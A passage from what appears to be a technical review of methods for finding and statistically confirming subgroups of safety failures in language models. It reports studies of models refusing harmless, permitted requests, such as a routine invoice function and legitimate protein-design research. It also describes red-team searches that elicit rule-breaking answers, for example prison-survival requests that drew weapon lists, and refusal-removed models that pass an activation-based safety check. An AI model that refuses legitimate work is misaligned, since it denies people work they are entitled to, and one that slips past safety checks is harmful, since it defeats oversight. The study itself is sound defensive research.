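*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) adapts this to conversations in which language models failed at a shared task. A language model described what went wrong in each conversation, without a list of failure types to choose from. The k-means algorithm then sorted embeddings of the descriptions into 16 clusters, a number fixed in advance. The same language model named the clusters and was not allowed to use vague words such as "communicate" and "verification". A developer could apply the same steps to harmful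 answers.

K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not the failures form natural groups. Identifying a weak subgroup also requires comparing each cluster with the full set of prompts. If 30% of the harmful answers are replies to Korean prompts, Korean is a weakness only if it makes up less than 30% of all prompts. The number of clusters is also hard to interpret. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found that models with higher error rates had more failure clusters (a correlation of 0.864) and took this as a sign that their failures were more diverse. But a clustering method may also find more groups simply because it has more failures to sort.

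People can check which failures belong together, and they may not need to check many. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language. The program first requested labels for the comments whose group membership was least certain. With 250 labels out of a possible 12,504, it identified members of one group with 85.8% accuracy. Groups defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to find than groups defined by readers' reactions, probably because their members share vocabulary. People had defined all these groups beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method finds unknown ones.

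*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks for categories of request that make a chat model break one of 12 rules, such as not encouraging illegal behaviour. One of its algorithms keeps the five worst answers found so far and has a language model describe what the requests behind them have in common. It then generates new requests that fit all or part of the description, and a trained scoring model rates the answers. Such a description could cover, for example, requests for a list of prison survival items, which GPT-4.1 mini often answered by listing weapons and other contraband.

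Rahn and colleagues scored each category by its average over 16 requests. For illegal behaviour in GPT-4.1 mini, the best category scored 2.13 with this algorithm, 2.40 with one based on reinforcement learning, and −1.63 with random search. Random search had the same budget of 102,400 requests and also kept its best category, so lucky draws can't easily explain the gap. But the best category's average doesn't show how often the named categories still scored high on new requests.

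In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) present SURF, a tool that combines features of prompts, such as "restricts the answer to yes or no", and concentrates on features that appear in the worst failures. It needs only the model's answers. They used it to find ordinary behaviour that occurred in the wrong situations, including refusals of harmless requests. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a routine function that mentioned invoices and vouchers.

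The researchers then took the 45 highest-scoring prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version. Most failure rates were in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than with the original wording, so neither chance in sampling nor the exact wording explains the failures. However, rewordings stay close to the original prompt, so this test is easier to pass than one that uses new prompts written from a category's description.

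In four of the seven models, all 75 prompts that SURF returned led to an unwarranted refusal, compared with 1% in Claude Opus 4.5. These figures show how easily the search found prompts that cause unwarranted refusals in each model, but not how often users would write them.

### Starting from the training data

A developer with the training data can list the features that distinguish harmful or unusual examples from the rest, then test prompts that have those features. Sometimes counting words is enough to find such a feature. Murray and colleagues found that "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data for Tülu 3, an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, and that 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The finished model sometimes answers formally worded requests with code that the user didn't ask for.

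For less obvious features, Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF, which traces a failure back to the training data. A language model lists ten features of every training prompt and ten of every answer. Given a bad answer, TURF finds the 1,000 answer features most similar to the one that made it bad, then counts which prompt features occur in the same training examples. For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 matches came from examples whose prompts used elaborate formal vocabulary.

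A high count shows only an association, so Murray and colleagues tested one suspected cause by retraining. Tülu 3 had been trained on about 250 examples that rejected false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when a question had the same form. Removing those training examples, or adding ones that accepted true claims, reduced these denials.

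Testing with matched prompts takes fewer resources. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets often contains LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and its answers often call a software library that the model can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and got fewer answers right. In another test, they rewrote logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples. Accuracy fell by 14% for Tülu 3 but barely changed for Qwen2 7B, the comparison model.

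These failures are mostly annoying rather than dangerous, but nobody introduced them deliberately. As Dubiński and colleagues point out, they make it more plausible that harmful examples in ordinary training data could also produce behaviour tied to a format.

A search for unusual training examples can't find weaknesses that come from missing data. If a language has no safety examples, the search has nothing to find, and the developer must compare the safety data with the prompts people send. Visible features can also be the wrong ones to look at. For example, requests for honesty brought back misalignment after inoculation. TURF searches only the supervised examples, but Tülu 3 also went through preference training and reinforcement learning.

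### Looking inside the model

With the weights, a researcher can look for signs of a problem without first finding a prompt that triggers it. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, measured how far apart a model's activations are for harmful and harmless requests. He used 16 matched pairs, such as questions about building an explosive device and building a birdhouse, and projected the activations onto the direction between the two averages. The measure is

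separation = (average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

A separation above 3.5 counts as a pass. Messenger compared separation with the share of 20 harmful requests that each of 14 models complied with. The correlation was −0.546 (p = 0.043), so models with greater separation tended to comply less. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.423, and not statistically significant.

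The result seems to come mostly from the contrast between models with and without working safety training. Among the six ordinary chat models that passed, the correlation, calculated from Messenger's figures, is close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a separation of 5.67 and complied with 57% of the requests, while Gemma 2 9B had a separation of 4.66 and complied with 5%. The measure is also imprecise. Messenger classified each of the 14 models using thresholds set on the other 13, and the result matched the model's label in ten cases.

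Two models passed the separation check despite complying with nearly every request. One was a Gemma model altered to remove refusals. Its harmful and harmless activations remained far apart, but its refusal direction had turned, which only a comparison with the original model revealed. The other was a fine-tuned Llama model that kept both the separation and the direction, so neither check caught it. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and still fail to refuse.

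The check's main limitation for finding subgroups is that it gives each model one overall score. It might flag a bad run or checkpoint, but it can't show which prompts fail. Measuring how well a model separates harmful from harmless prompts in each topic or language wouldn't necessarily help, since Llama 3.1 8B separated them poorly in German but rarely complied with the harmful German prompts.

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between models that refuse equally well. They took two copies of Qwen1.5 at each of three sizes, trained one copy on 1,000 harmful examples, and then gave both the same safety training on 1,000 examples. Both copies ended with attack success rates near zero on HarmBench. The researchers repeated the comparison three times for each size.

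DangerLens translates a model's activations at each layer into the 20 words they most strongly suggest. A judge model then counts the words that name a harmful aim or a means of achieving it, but not words that express recognition of danger or name a safety measure. For instance, a model might refuse a request to deceive someone while "phishing" is among the 20 words. Yang and colleagues averaged the counts over 800 prompts and four points in each answer.

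At all three model sizes, the copy with the harmful history had more such words on average. The 4-billion-parameter model had the largest gap, 0.106 words per list, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. When the researchers trained both copies on the same new harmful examples, the copy with the harmful history started giving harmful answers sooner. So two checkpoints with the same refusal rate may differ in how easily later training undoes their safety.

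The gap does not identify a prompt on which either copy misbehaves now. Measuring it also requires a matched copy with a clean history, which a developer who suspects a problem in a single finished model will rarely have. Human reviewers confirmed that 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms were relevant to the requests, but they did not check the judge's harder decision about whether a word expressed a harmful aim or a warning.

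### Confirming candidates on fresh samples

Selecting the prompts that score worst inflates their measured rate of harmful answers, even when some of them really do expose a weakness in the model. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 40% of the time on five prompts and 5% of the time on 95 others. A tester samples ten answers to each prompt and keeps the ten prompts with the most harmful answers. The average result is roughly as follows.

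| Prompts among the worst ten | Number | Harm rate in the first answers | Harm rate in new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly weak | 4.5 | 43% | 40% |
| Ordinary but unlucky | 5.5 | 22% | 5% |
| All ten | 10 | 31% | 21% |

The measured rate is about ten points too high, and more than half of the selected prompts are no worse than the rest. Generating new answers separates the two groups, because the rate stays near 40% on the truly weak prompts and falls back to 5% on the others.

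A tester can avoid the inflated rate by splitting the data before looking at it, then choosing candidates on one half and measuring them on the other. Chang and colleagues did this with the answers to each prompt. This can confirm only that those particular prompts are weak. Testing a claim about a prompt family requires new prompts from that family, and testing a claim about a training recipe requires new training runs.

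Many candidates can fail at the second stage. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5's error rates on long-document questions with and without each of 34 properties. In the first half of the data, 20 properties showed a difference of at least ten percentage points. Only three showed a difference that large, in the same direction, in the second half. For one property, the difference shrank from 36 points to 5.

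Repantis and colleagues also require testers to fix the list of properties before seeing the errors in either half. This matters for slice discovery, which uses failures to find the groups. The same failures can't also confirm a group, so the tester needs a third set of examples or must collect new ones.

Even then, the procedure can confirm subgroups that aren't real. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no property had any real effect, the full procedure still selected at least one property from the first half in 23% of trials and confirmed at least one in the second half in 8.5%. It can also miss real subgroups when samples are small. In simulations with 115 questions divided between the two halves, it confirmed a true difference of ten points only 1.5% of the time.

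## How to test whether a subgroup is real

A developer can confirm that one model fails more often than another by collecting new answers from both. Estimating how often the same training recipe will produce such a model also requires several training runs and a way to tell real differences between them from chance.

### More variation than chance allows

In an invented case, a developer trains ten models with ten seeds and draws 100 answers from each. The numbers of harmful answers are 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 16, which is 2% on average. Before asking what went wrong with the last seed, the developer should check whether the counts vary more than they would if all ten models had the same 2% rate. The homogeneity statistic measures this:

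X² = Σⱼ (xⱼ − n p̄)² / (n p̄ (1 − p̄))

Here xⱼ is the number of harmful answers from seed j, n is the 100 answers per seed, and p̄ is the average rate. If all the models share one rate, X² averages 9, which is the number of seeds minus one (the degrees of freedom). In the invented case X² is about 113, so the counts vary 12.6 times as much as expected by chance. This excess is called overdispersion.

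The chi-square distribution is normally used to convert X² to a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference. This is reliable only when each group has enough expected events, often taken to be five or more, and each seed here has only two. A permutation test avoids the problem because it doesn't use the chi-square distribution. The developer pools all 1,000 labels, shuffles them, assigns 100 to each seed and recalculates X². After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles in which X² was at least as large as in the real data. With these counts, fewer than one shuffle in a hundred billion would produce an X² of 113 or more.

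The choice of method matters more when the last seed is left out. For the other nine seeds, X² is about 9.5 on 8 degrees of freedom, and the chi-square curve gives a p-value of 0.30. But four harmful answers can fall on nine seeds in only five patterns, such as one each on four seeds or all four on the same seed, so X² can take only five values, and a smooth curve approximates their distribution badly. In a permutation test, about 54% of shuffles give an X² of 9.5 or more, which is a p-value of about 0.54.

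The developer removed the worst seed because of its result, which makes the other nine look more alike than nine new seeds would. Neither p-value is therefore reliable evidence that nine seeds agree and one is bad. Even if all ten seeds had the same rate and the counts were large, X² for the nine left after dropping the highest would average about 6, instead of the 8 expected for nine new seeds. If the rates come from a single distribution with a long tail, dropping the top seed also removes the best evidence of the tail. It lowers the reported harm rate too, since the nine remaining models average 0.4% but all ten average 2%. An exclusion rule fixed in advance, such as leaving out runs that crashed, is safer because it doesn't depend on the harm rate.

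The developer should also shuffle labels only among answers to the same prompt. Suppose every seed answers the same 100 prompts once, and two of the prompts always get a harmful answer while the rest never do. Every seed then has exactly two harmful answers and X² is zero, which is less variation than shuffling across all prompts would produce. If different seeds answered different prompts, a seed could look worse just because its prompts were harder, and no shuffle would correct for that.

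Overdispersion also reduces what the answers reveal about the recipe's average. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers in each group and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same group. A design effect of 12.6 with 100 answers per seed implies a correlation of about 0.12. The 1,000 answers therefore estimate the recipe's average about as precisely as 79 independent answers would. Kaur treats this effective number as a rough guide only, and recommends a model of the grouping itself for the final interval.

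### One model for prompts, runs and training

The homogeneity test covers only one kind of difference, and only after training. A logistic model can separate several at once. It adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds of harm. For prompt i and run j, with T equal to 0 before safety training and 1 after it, the model is

log odds of harm = a + bT + pᵢ + uᵢT + rⱼ + vⱼT + wᵢⱼT

where a is the average log odds before training. The other terms answer different questions.

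| Term | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| b | How much does training change the odds of harm on average? |
| pᵢ | Which prompts drew more harm before training? |
| uᵢ | Does training work less well on some prompts? |
| rⱼ | Did the runs start from models that already differed? |
| vⱼ | Does training work less well in some runs? |
| wᵢⱼ | After training, do different runs fail on different prompts? |

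If safety training works evenly, uᵢ, vⱼ and wᵢⱼ are all zero, however large pᵢ is. If harm survives on prompts that contain a certain cue, uᵢ is higher for those prompts. If the amount of harm that survives depends on the run, vⱼ or wᵢⱼ varies. The term rⱼ is zero when all the runs start from one base model. If they start from different base models, the equation also needs a prompt-by-run term for the models before safety training.

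Many datasets contain too little information to estimate the full model. Without rates from before training, only the sum of pᵢ and uᵢ can be estimated, so a prompt that was always hard looks the same as one that training failed to fix. With only one answer for each pair of prompt and run, wᵢⱼ can't be separated from the randomness in sampling that answer.

With hundreds of prompts, estimating each uᵢ separately would be very imprecise. Researchers usually fit a mixed-effects model, which treats these effects as random draws from a bell curve and estimates how widely the curve spreads. To test for uneven safety training, the model must let both the starting level, pᵢ, and the training effect, uᵢ, vary by prompt. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tests an interaction between two experimental settings and gives each prompt its own starting level. That accounts for repeated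 answers to the same prompt, but assumes that the settings have the same effect on every prompt. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, gives each task both its own starting level and its own treatment effect.

The coding study's logistic mixed model could not be estimated, so the researchers modelled the probability of a correct result directly. Safety data can cause a similar problem, because a prompt with no harmful answers has log odds of minus infinity. But switching to probabilities changes what counts as an even effect. If the odds of harm fall twentyfold on every prompt, a logistic model will show no interaction, but a model of probabilities can show a strong one. A logistic model that pulls extreme estimates towards the average keeps the odds scale, though results for prompts with no harmful answers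 then depend partly on how strongly it pulls.

### Testing an interaction

Interactions are hard to estimate from few misaligned answers, as the repair of GPT-4o with 10,000 HHH examples shows. The coding cue raised the odds of a misaligned answer about 7.4-fold before the repair and about tenfold after it. The interaction is the ratio of the second figure to the first, about 1.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that the repair cut the odds by the same factor with and without the cue. Only about eleven answers were misaligned after the repair, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 11. The repair could therefore have cut the odds by a factor eleven times as large without the cue as with it, or six times as large with the cue as without it. The interval probably understates the uncertainty, because it treats the answers as independent and the rates before the repair as exact.

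Detecting an interaction generally takes more data than detecting an average effect. Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of answers with and without a cue, both before and after training. The average effect of training is the difference between two halves of the data. The interaction is the difference between the training effect with the cue and the training effect without it, and each of those effects is estimated from only half the data. The interaction's standard error is about twice as large as the average effect's, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes roughly four times as many answers.

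Testing each seed separately doesn't test whether the seeds differ. For Llama 3.1 70B trained on insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found a significant gap of 2.06 with one seed and a non-significant gap of 0.99 with the other. The smaller gap's p-value of 0.051 implies a standard error of about 0.51. The two gaps differ by 1.07. If the larger gap is about as uncertain as the smaller one, that difference has a standard error of 0.72 and a p-value of about 0.14, so it could easily be chance.

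### Why the run is the unit of replication

Even a significant difference between two seeds would apply only to those two models. A claim about seeds in general concerns models that nobody has trained yet, and each run provides one example of what the recipe can produce. If R runs give n answers each, the uncertainty in the recipe's average harm rate has two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between runs) / R + (variance from sampling) / (R × n)

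Collecting more answers per model reduces only the second part. In the invented example, the average rate of 2% has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points if all 1,000 answers are treated as independent, but 1.57 points if it is calculated from the ten models' rates. Collecting 10,000 answers from each model instead of 100 would reduce the larger figure only to about 1.5.

The same rule applies to comparing two recipes. If a developer trains three models with each recipe, there are 20 ways to split the six models into two groups of three. Even if all three models from one recipe are safer than all three from the other, a two-sided permutation test gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. Collecting more answers from each model can't lower this p-value, so getting a smaller one requires either more models or an assumption about how the rates are distributed. With four models per recipe, there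 are 70 ways to split them, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

The right unit to resample depends on the claim. Chang and colleagues calculated one interval by resampling the 25 pretraining datasets, which shows how far the average result might change with other datasets of this kind. They calculated others by resampling prompts, which shows how far the result for one dataset might change with other prompts.

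For claims about prompt families, the prompts are the replicates, but only if they differ enough to count separately. Twenty paraphrases of one request provide much less evidence about a topic than twenty different requests. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts that are close in meaning and gives each group a single success rate, so that near-copies don't inflate the sample size. But this assumes that prompts with similar meanings succeed equally often, which is doubtful for safety tests because changing one name in a template can change whether the model refuses.

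Published safety results don't always specify whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't report how many were harmful. Users therefore can't learn from the card how likely a single response is to be harmful.

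Kaur makes a similar point about human testers. An expert who tries 100 prompts, changing each one based on the last answer, has made one attempt to break the model. Counting the prompts as 100 independent trials would make a failed attack look like much stronger evidence of safety than it is.

### Prompts and models in RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a biology benchmark, shows with real data how much the unit can matter. It gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design and drew five answers to each. The prompts come in 47 sets of three. Within a set, the task stays the same, but the protein is either harmless, from a dangerous organism, or on a list of the most tightly controlled agents and toxins. The benchmark measures refusals of what its makers consider legitimate research, so a high refusal rate is not necessarily good. It compares finished models,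 so it can show where refusal varies but not what safety training changed.

Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Weidener and colleagues used a logistic regression on 18 of the models to test whether the provider predicts refusal, controlling for task type and risk level. The odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others.

Treating prompts as the independent units gave a 95% interval of 14.6 to 30.3 for this ratio. Treating models as the units gave an interval of 5.7 to 77.6, which is 3.6 times as wide on the logarithmic scale that the regression uses. Weidener and colleagues call the wider interval the honest answer, because the provider is a property of the model, not the prompt.

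Even the wider interval may be too narrow. Three of the four Anthropic models are successive versions of Claude Opus, and two of those gave different verdicts in only six of 703 matched trials. Nearly all the refusals carried the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues think a filter outside the model may explain the pattern. If so, the four models are closer to one independent observation than to four. The ratio would still describe what users of those models encounter, but it would be weak evidence about how the provider's next model will behave.

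Weidener and colleagues also report that prompts account for only 2.2% of the variance in refusal, and use this to justify a simpler model. They put the variance between prompts at 0.405 on the log-odds scale but don't give the formula for the percentage. The usual formula is

prompt share = σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

where σ² is the variance between prompts and π²/3, about 3.29, stands for the randomness of individual answers. With σ² = 0.405, this gives 11%, five times the published figure. The published figure may use a different scale or include other sources of variation, but the paper doesn't say so.

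A second regression in the same paper supports the higher figure. It estimates a variance of 0.85 between prompts and 2.70 between models. With a variance of 3.29 added for individual answers, prompts account for about 12% of the total and models for about 39%. The choice of model matters more than the choice of prompt, but the prompt still matters considerably. Its full effect is larger than 12%, because the regression removes differences between tasks and risk levels before it estimates the prompt variance. Refusal averaged 20% on the harmless proteins and 42% on the most tightly controlled ones.

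A share of 2.2% would also be too large to ignore. Each prompt has about 90 answers in the regression data. If 2.2% is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, the design effect is about 3, so the variance of an average refusal rate is about three times what it would be if the answers were independent.

RefusalBench also contains an apparent interaction. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, refusals rose from 32.9% to 76.6% on the harmless proteins and from 91.9% to 96.2% on the middle group. In percentage points, the rise was ten times as large on the harmless proteins as on the middle group. In odds ratios, it was only three times as large (6.7 compared with 2.2). Both versions refused every time on the most dangerous group, so results from that group can't be used to tell whether the newer version is more cautious.

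The benchmark found no significant difference between American and Asian models in how often they refused the harmless prompts (p = 0.39). This is very weak evidence that the two groups refuse at similar rates, because the planned comparison included only 10 American and six Asian models, and refusal rates varied widely within both groups. Weidener and colleagues say the test could not detect a moderate effect. Similarly, a test that finds no significant difference between seeds or prompt families supports the view that training works evenly only if the confidence interval excludes any difference large enough to matter.

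### A separate group or the end of a tail

When runs differ, the bad ones may form a separate group or may be the extreme end of a range. In the invented case, the model with 16 harmful answers could have learned something that the other nine did not. Or harm rates could vary smoothly across runs, with many close to zero and a few much higher. If the bad runs are a separate group, a developer may be able to find what sets them apart and reject them, but any cutoff within a smooth range would be arbitrary.

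The beta-binomial model assumes that harm rates vary smoothly across runs, following a flexible curve called a beta distribution, and that each run's answers vary by chance around its own rate. A two-group mixture assumes that a fraction of runs have one rate and the rest have another. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) can compare the two models after both are fitted to the ten invented counts. It falls as the fit improves and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better.

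| Model of the ten seeds | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all | 1 | 79.5 |
| Beta-binomial | 2 | 36.2 |
| Two groups, each with its own rate | 3 | 33.7 |

The counts rule out a single rate but barely distinguish between the other two models. A BIC difference of 2.5 corresponds to odds of only about 3 to 1 in favour of two groups, and BIC is unreliable with ten observations. The fitted beta-binomial predicts that about 2% of runs would have a harm rate above 16%, and that a set of ten would include at least one such run about a fifth of the time. A run like the tenth would therefore be unusual, but it could plausibly occur without a separate group.

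Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, combine the two ideas by fitting a mixture of up to four beta distributions, which allows for several groups with variation inside each. They use BIC to select the number of distributions. Their data are repeated attempts by language models at mathematics and science questions, with questions in place of runs. A single distribution was selected in 95% of the fits.

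The questions may still fall into distinct groups despite that result. Each extra beta distribution adds three parameters, which carry a penalty of about 10 BIC points with 30 questions, so BIC can miss a small group. A single beta distribution can also be U-shaped, with most of its weight near 0% and 100%, and so fit two very different groups. Tironi and colleagues mainly wanted to predict success rates over many attempts, for which the number of groups matters little, and they note that BIC may not be the best criterion.

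The number of answers per run also limits what these models can show. With one answer per run, all distributions of failure rates with the same average predict the same results. With repeated answers, researchers can tell whether failures are concentrated in certain runs, and with more answers per run, they can estimate the shape of the distribution.

A bootstrapped likelihood ratio test replaces BIC's fixed penalty with simulation. The ordinary likelihood ratio test compares how well two models fit and looks the result up in a chi-square table. The table doesn't apply here, because if there is no second group, its rate has no meaning and its size is zero, the lowest possible value. The developer instead follows these steps:

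1. Fit the beta-binomial and the two-group mixture to the real counts, and calculate twice the difference in log-likelihood, a measure of fit.
2. Use the fitted beta-binomial to simulate thousands of new sets of ten seeds, none of which contains a separate group.
3. Fit both models to each simulated set and calculate the same difference.
4. Find the share of simulated differences at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

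In the invented case, the observed difference is about 4.8. The simulation shows whether that is unusual by measuring how often the mixture fits a long tail equally well by chance. The developer should also simulate data from the two-group model. If most of those datasets fail to give a significant result, a non-significant result on the observed data is only weak evidence against a subgroup.

The dip test makes no assumption about the shape of each group. It measures how far the observed distribution of rates is from the nearest distribution with a single peak. A large distance, or dip, suggests two or more peaks. But one distant seed can't create a peak. A single-peaked distribution with a thin tail fits nine low rates and one high rate as closely as ten points allow, so the dip test would never detect a separate group in the invented case.

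The dip test also uses measured rates, which include sampling noise. With ten answers per run, models with true rates of 5% and 30% would often get the same count, which would fill in the gap between the groups. Ten answers can also create false gaps, because the measured rates can only be multiples of 10%. The test is more useful with dozens of runs and hundreds of answers from each.

The nine inoculated models clearly differ, with rates on one prompt ranging from 0% to 90%, but the range alone doesn't show whether they learned two distinct rules or many intermediate ones. More seeds and a second measurement would both help. If the same models also stood apart on different prompts, a separate group would be more plausible.

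### Too many comparisons

Testing many subgroups will produce some false alarms. If a developer tests each of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories at the usual 5% level and none really differs, about two will look significant on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 90%. Comparing every pair among ten seeds takes 45 tests, so a single test of overall variation should come first.

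The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 44 categories, a result then needs a p-value below about 0.0011. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but it can miss many real differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. The developer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

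k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k / m) × 5%

That result and all those before it count as significant. With 44 tests, if only one category stands out, its p-value must be below 0.0011, but if three stand out, the third-smallest p-value only needs to be below 0.0034. The method is better suited to a first search, where one false lead among 20 is acceptable, than to a final claim that a particular topic is unsafe.

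Either correction works only if it counts all the tests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* names a set of primary tests, applies the Benjamini-Hochberg method to them and labels the rest exploratory. Chang and colleagues fixed each prediction and the rule for interpreting the result before running the experiment. Recording the plan matters because a researcher may try several cues, judges and thresholds before settling on one, and readers can't correct for attempts the paper leaves out. When the number of attempts is unknown, confirming the result on new data is safer than any correction.

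### How many seeds are enough

If a fraction q of seeds produce a bad model, the chance that none of R seeds produces one is (1 − q)ᴿ. The table shows how often an experiment with three seeds would miss the problem, and how many seeds are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad model.

| Share of seeds that give a bad model | Chance that three seeds miss it | Seeds needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
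|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

Studies in this field commonly use three seeds, which are enough to show that an effect appears more than once but give little information about rare failures. If all three models are safe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of bad seeds is 63%, and if ten are safe, it is 26%. For larger samples with no failures, Kaur cites the rule of three, which gives a limit of about 3 divided by the number of trials.

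Finding one bad model in ten, as in the invented case, doesn't show how common such failures are, because the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. A developer who wants to study the bad models as a group needs several of them. If 10% of seeds fail, the developer needs 42 seeds for an 80% chance of getting at least three bad models.

These numbers assume that the developer recognises a bad model, which takes few answers if the model often fails on the tested prompts. A model with a 16% harm rate, for example, has a 97% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 20. A developer could therefore draw 20 answers from each model and collect a larger, fresh sample from any that gave a harmful one. If the bad model fails only on untested prompts, training more seeds or drawing more answers to the tested prompts will not reveal it.

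Detecting rare failures and small differences between prompt families requires many more prompts. Kaur calculates that a two-sided test needs about 4,670 prompts for each of the two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Most public benchmarks have a few hundred prompts.

Collecting more prompts and answers usually takes little compute, but additional training runs take much more. Post-training one of Chang and colleagues' billion-parameter models takes about 30 processor-hours, so 29 would take about 870. Pretraining each one separately as well would raise the total to about 22,500 processor-hours. Each post-training run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 takes about nine days, so 29 runs in sequence would take most of a year. Developers of large models will rarely be able to measure a 10% failure rate among seeds, so they have more reason to test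 each model they intend to release than to rely on results from an earlier run.
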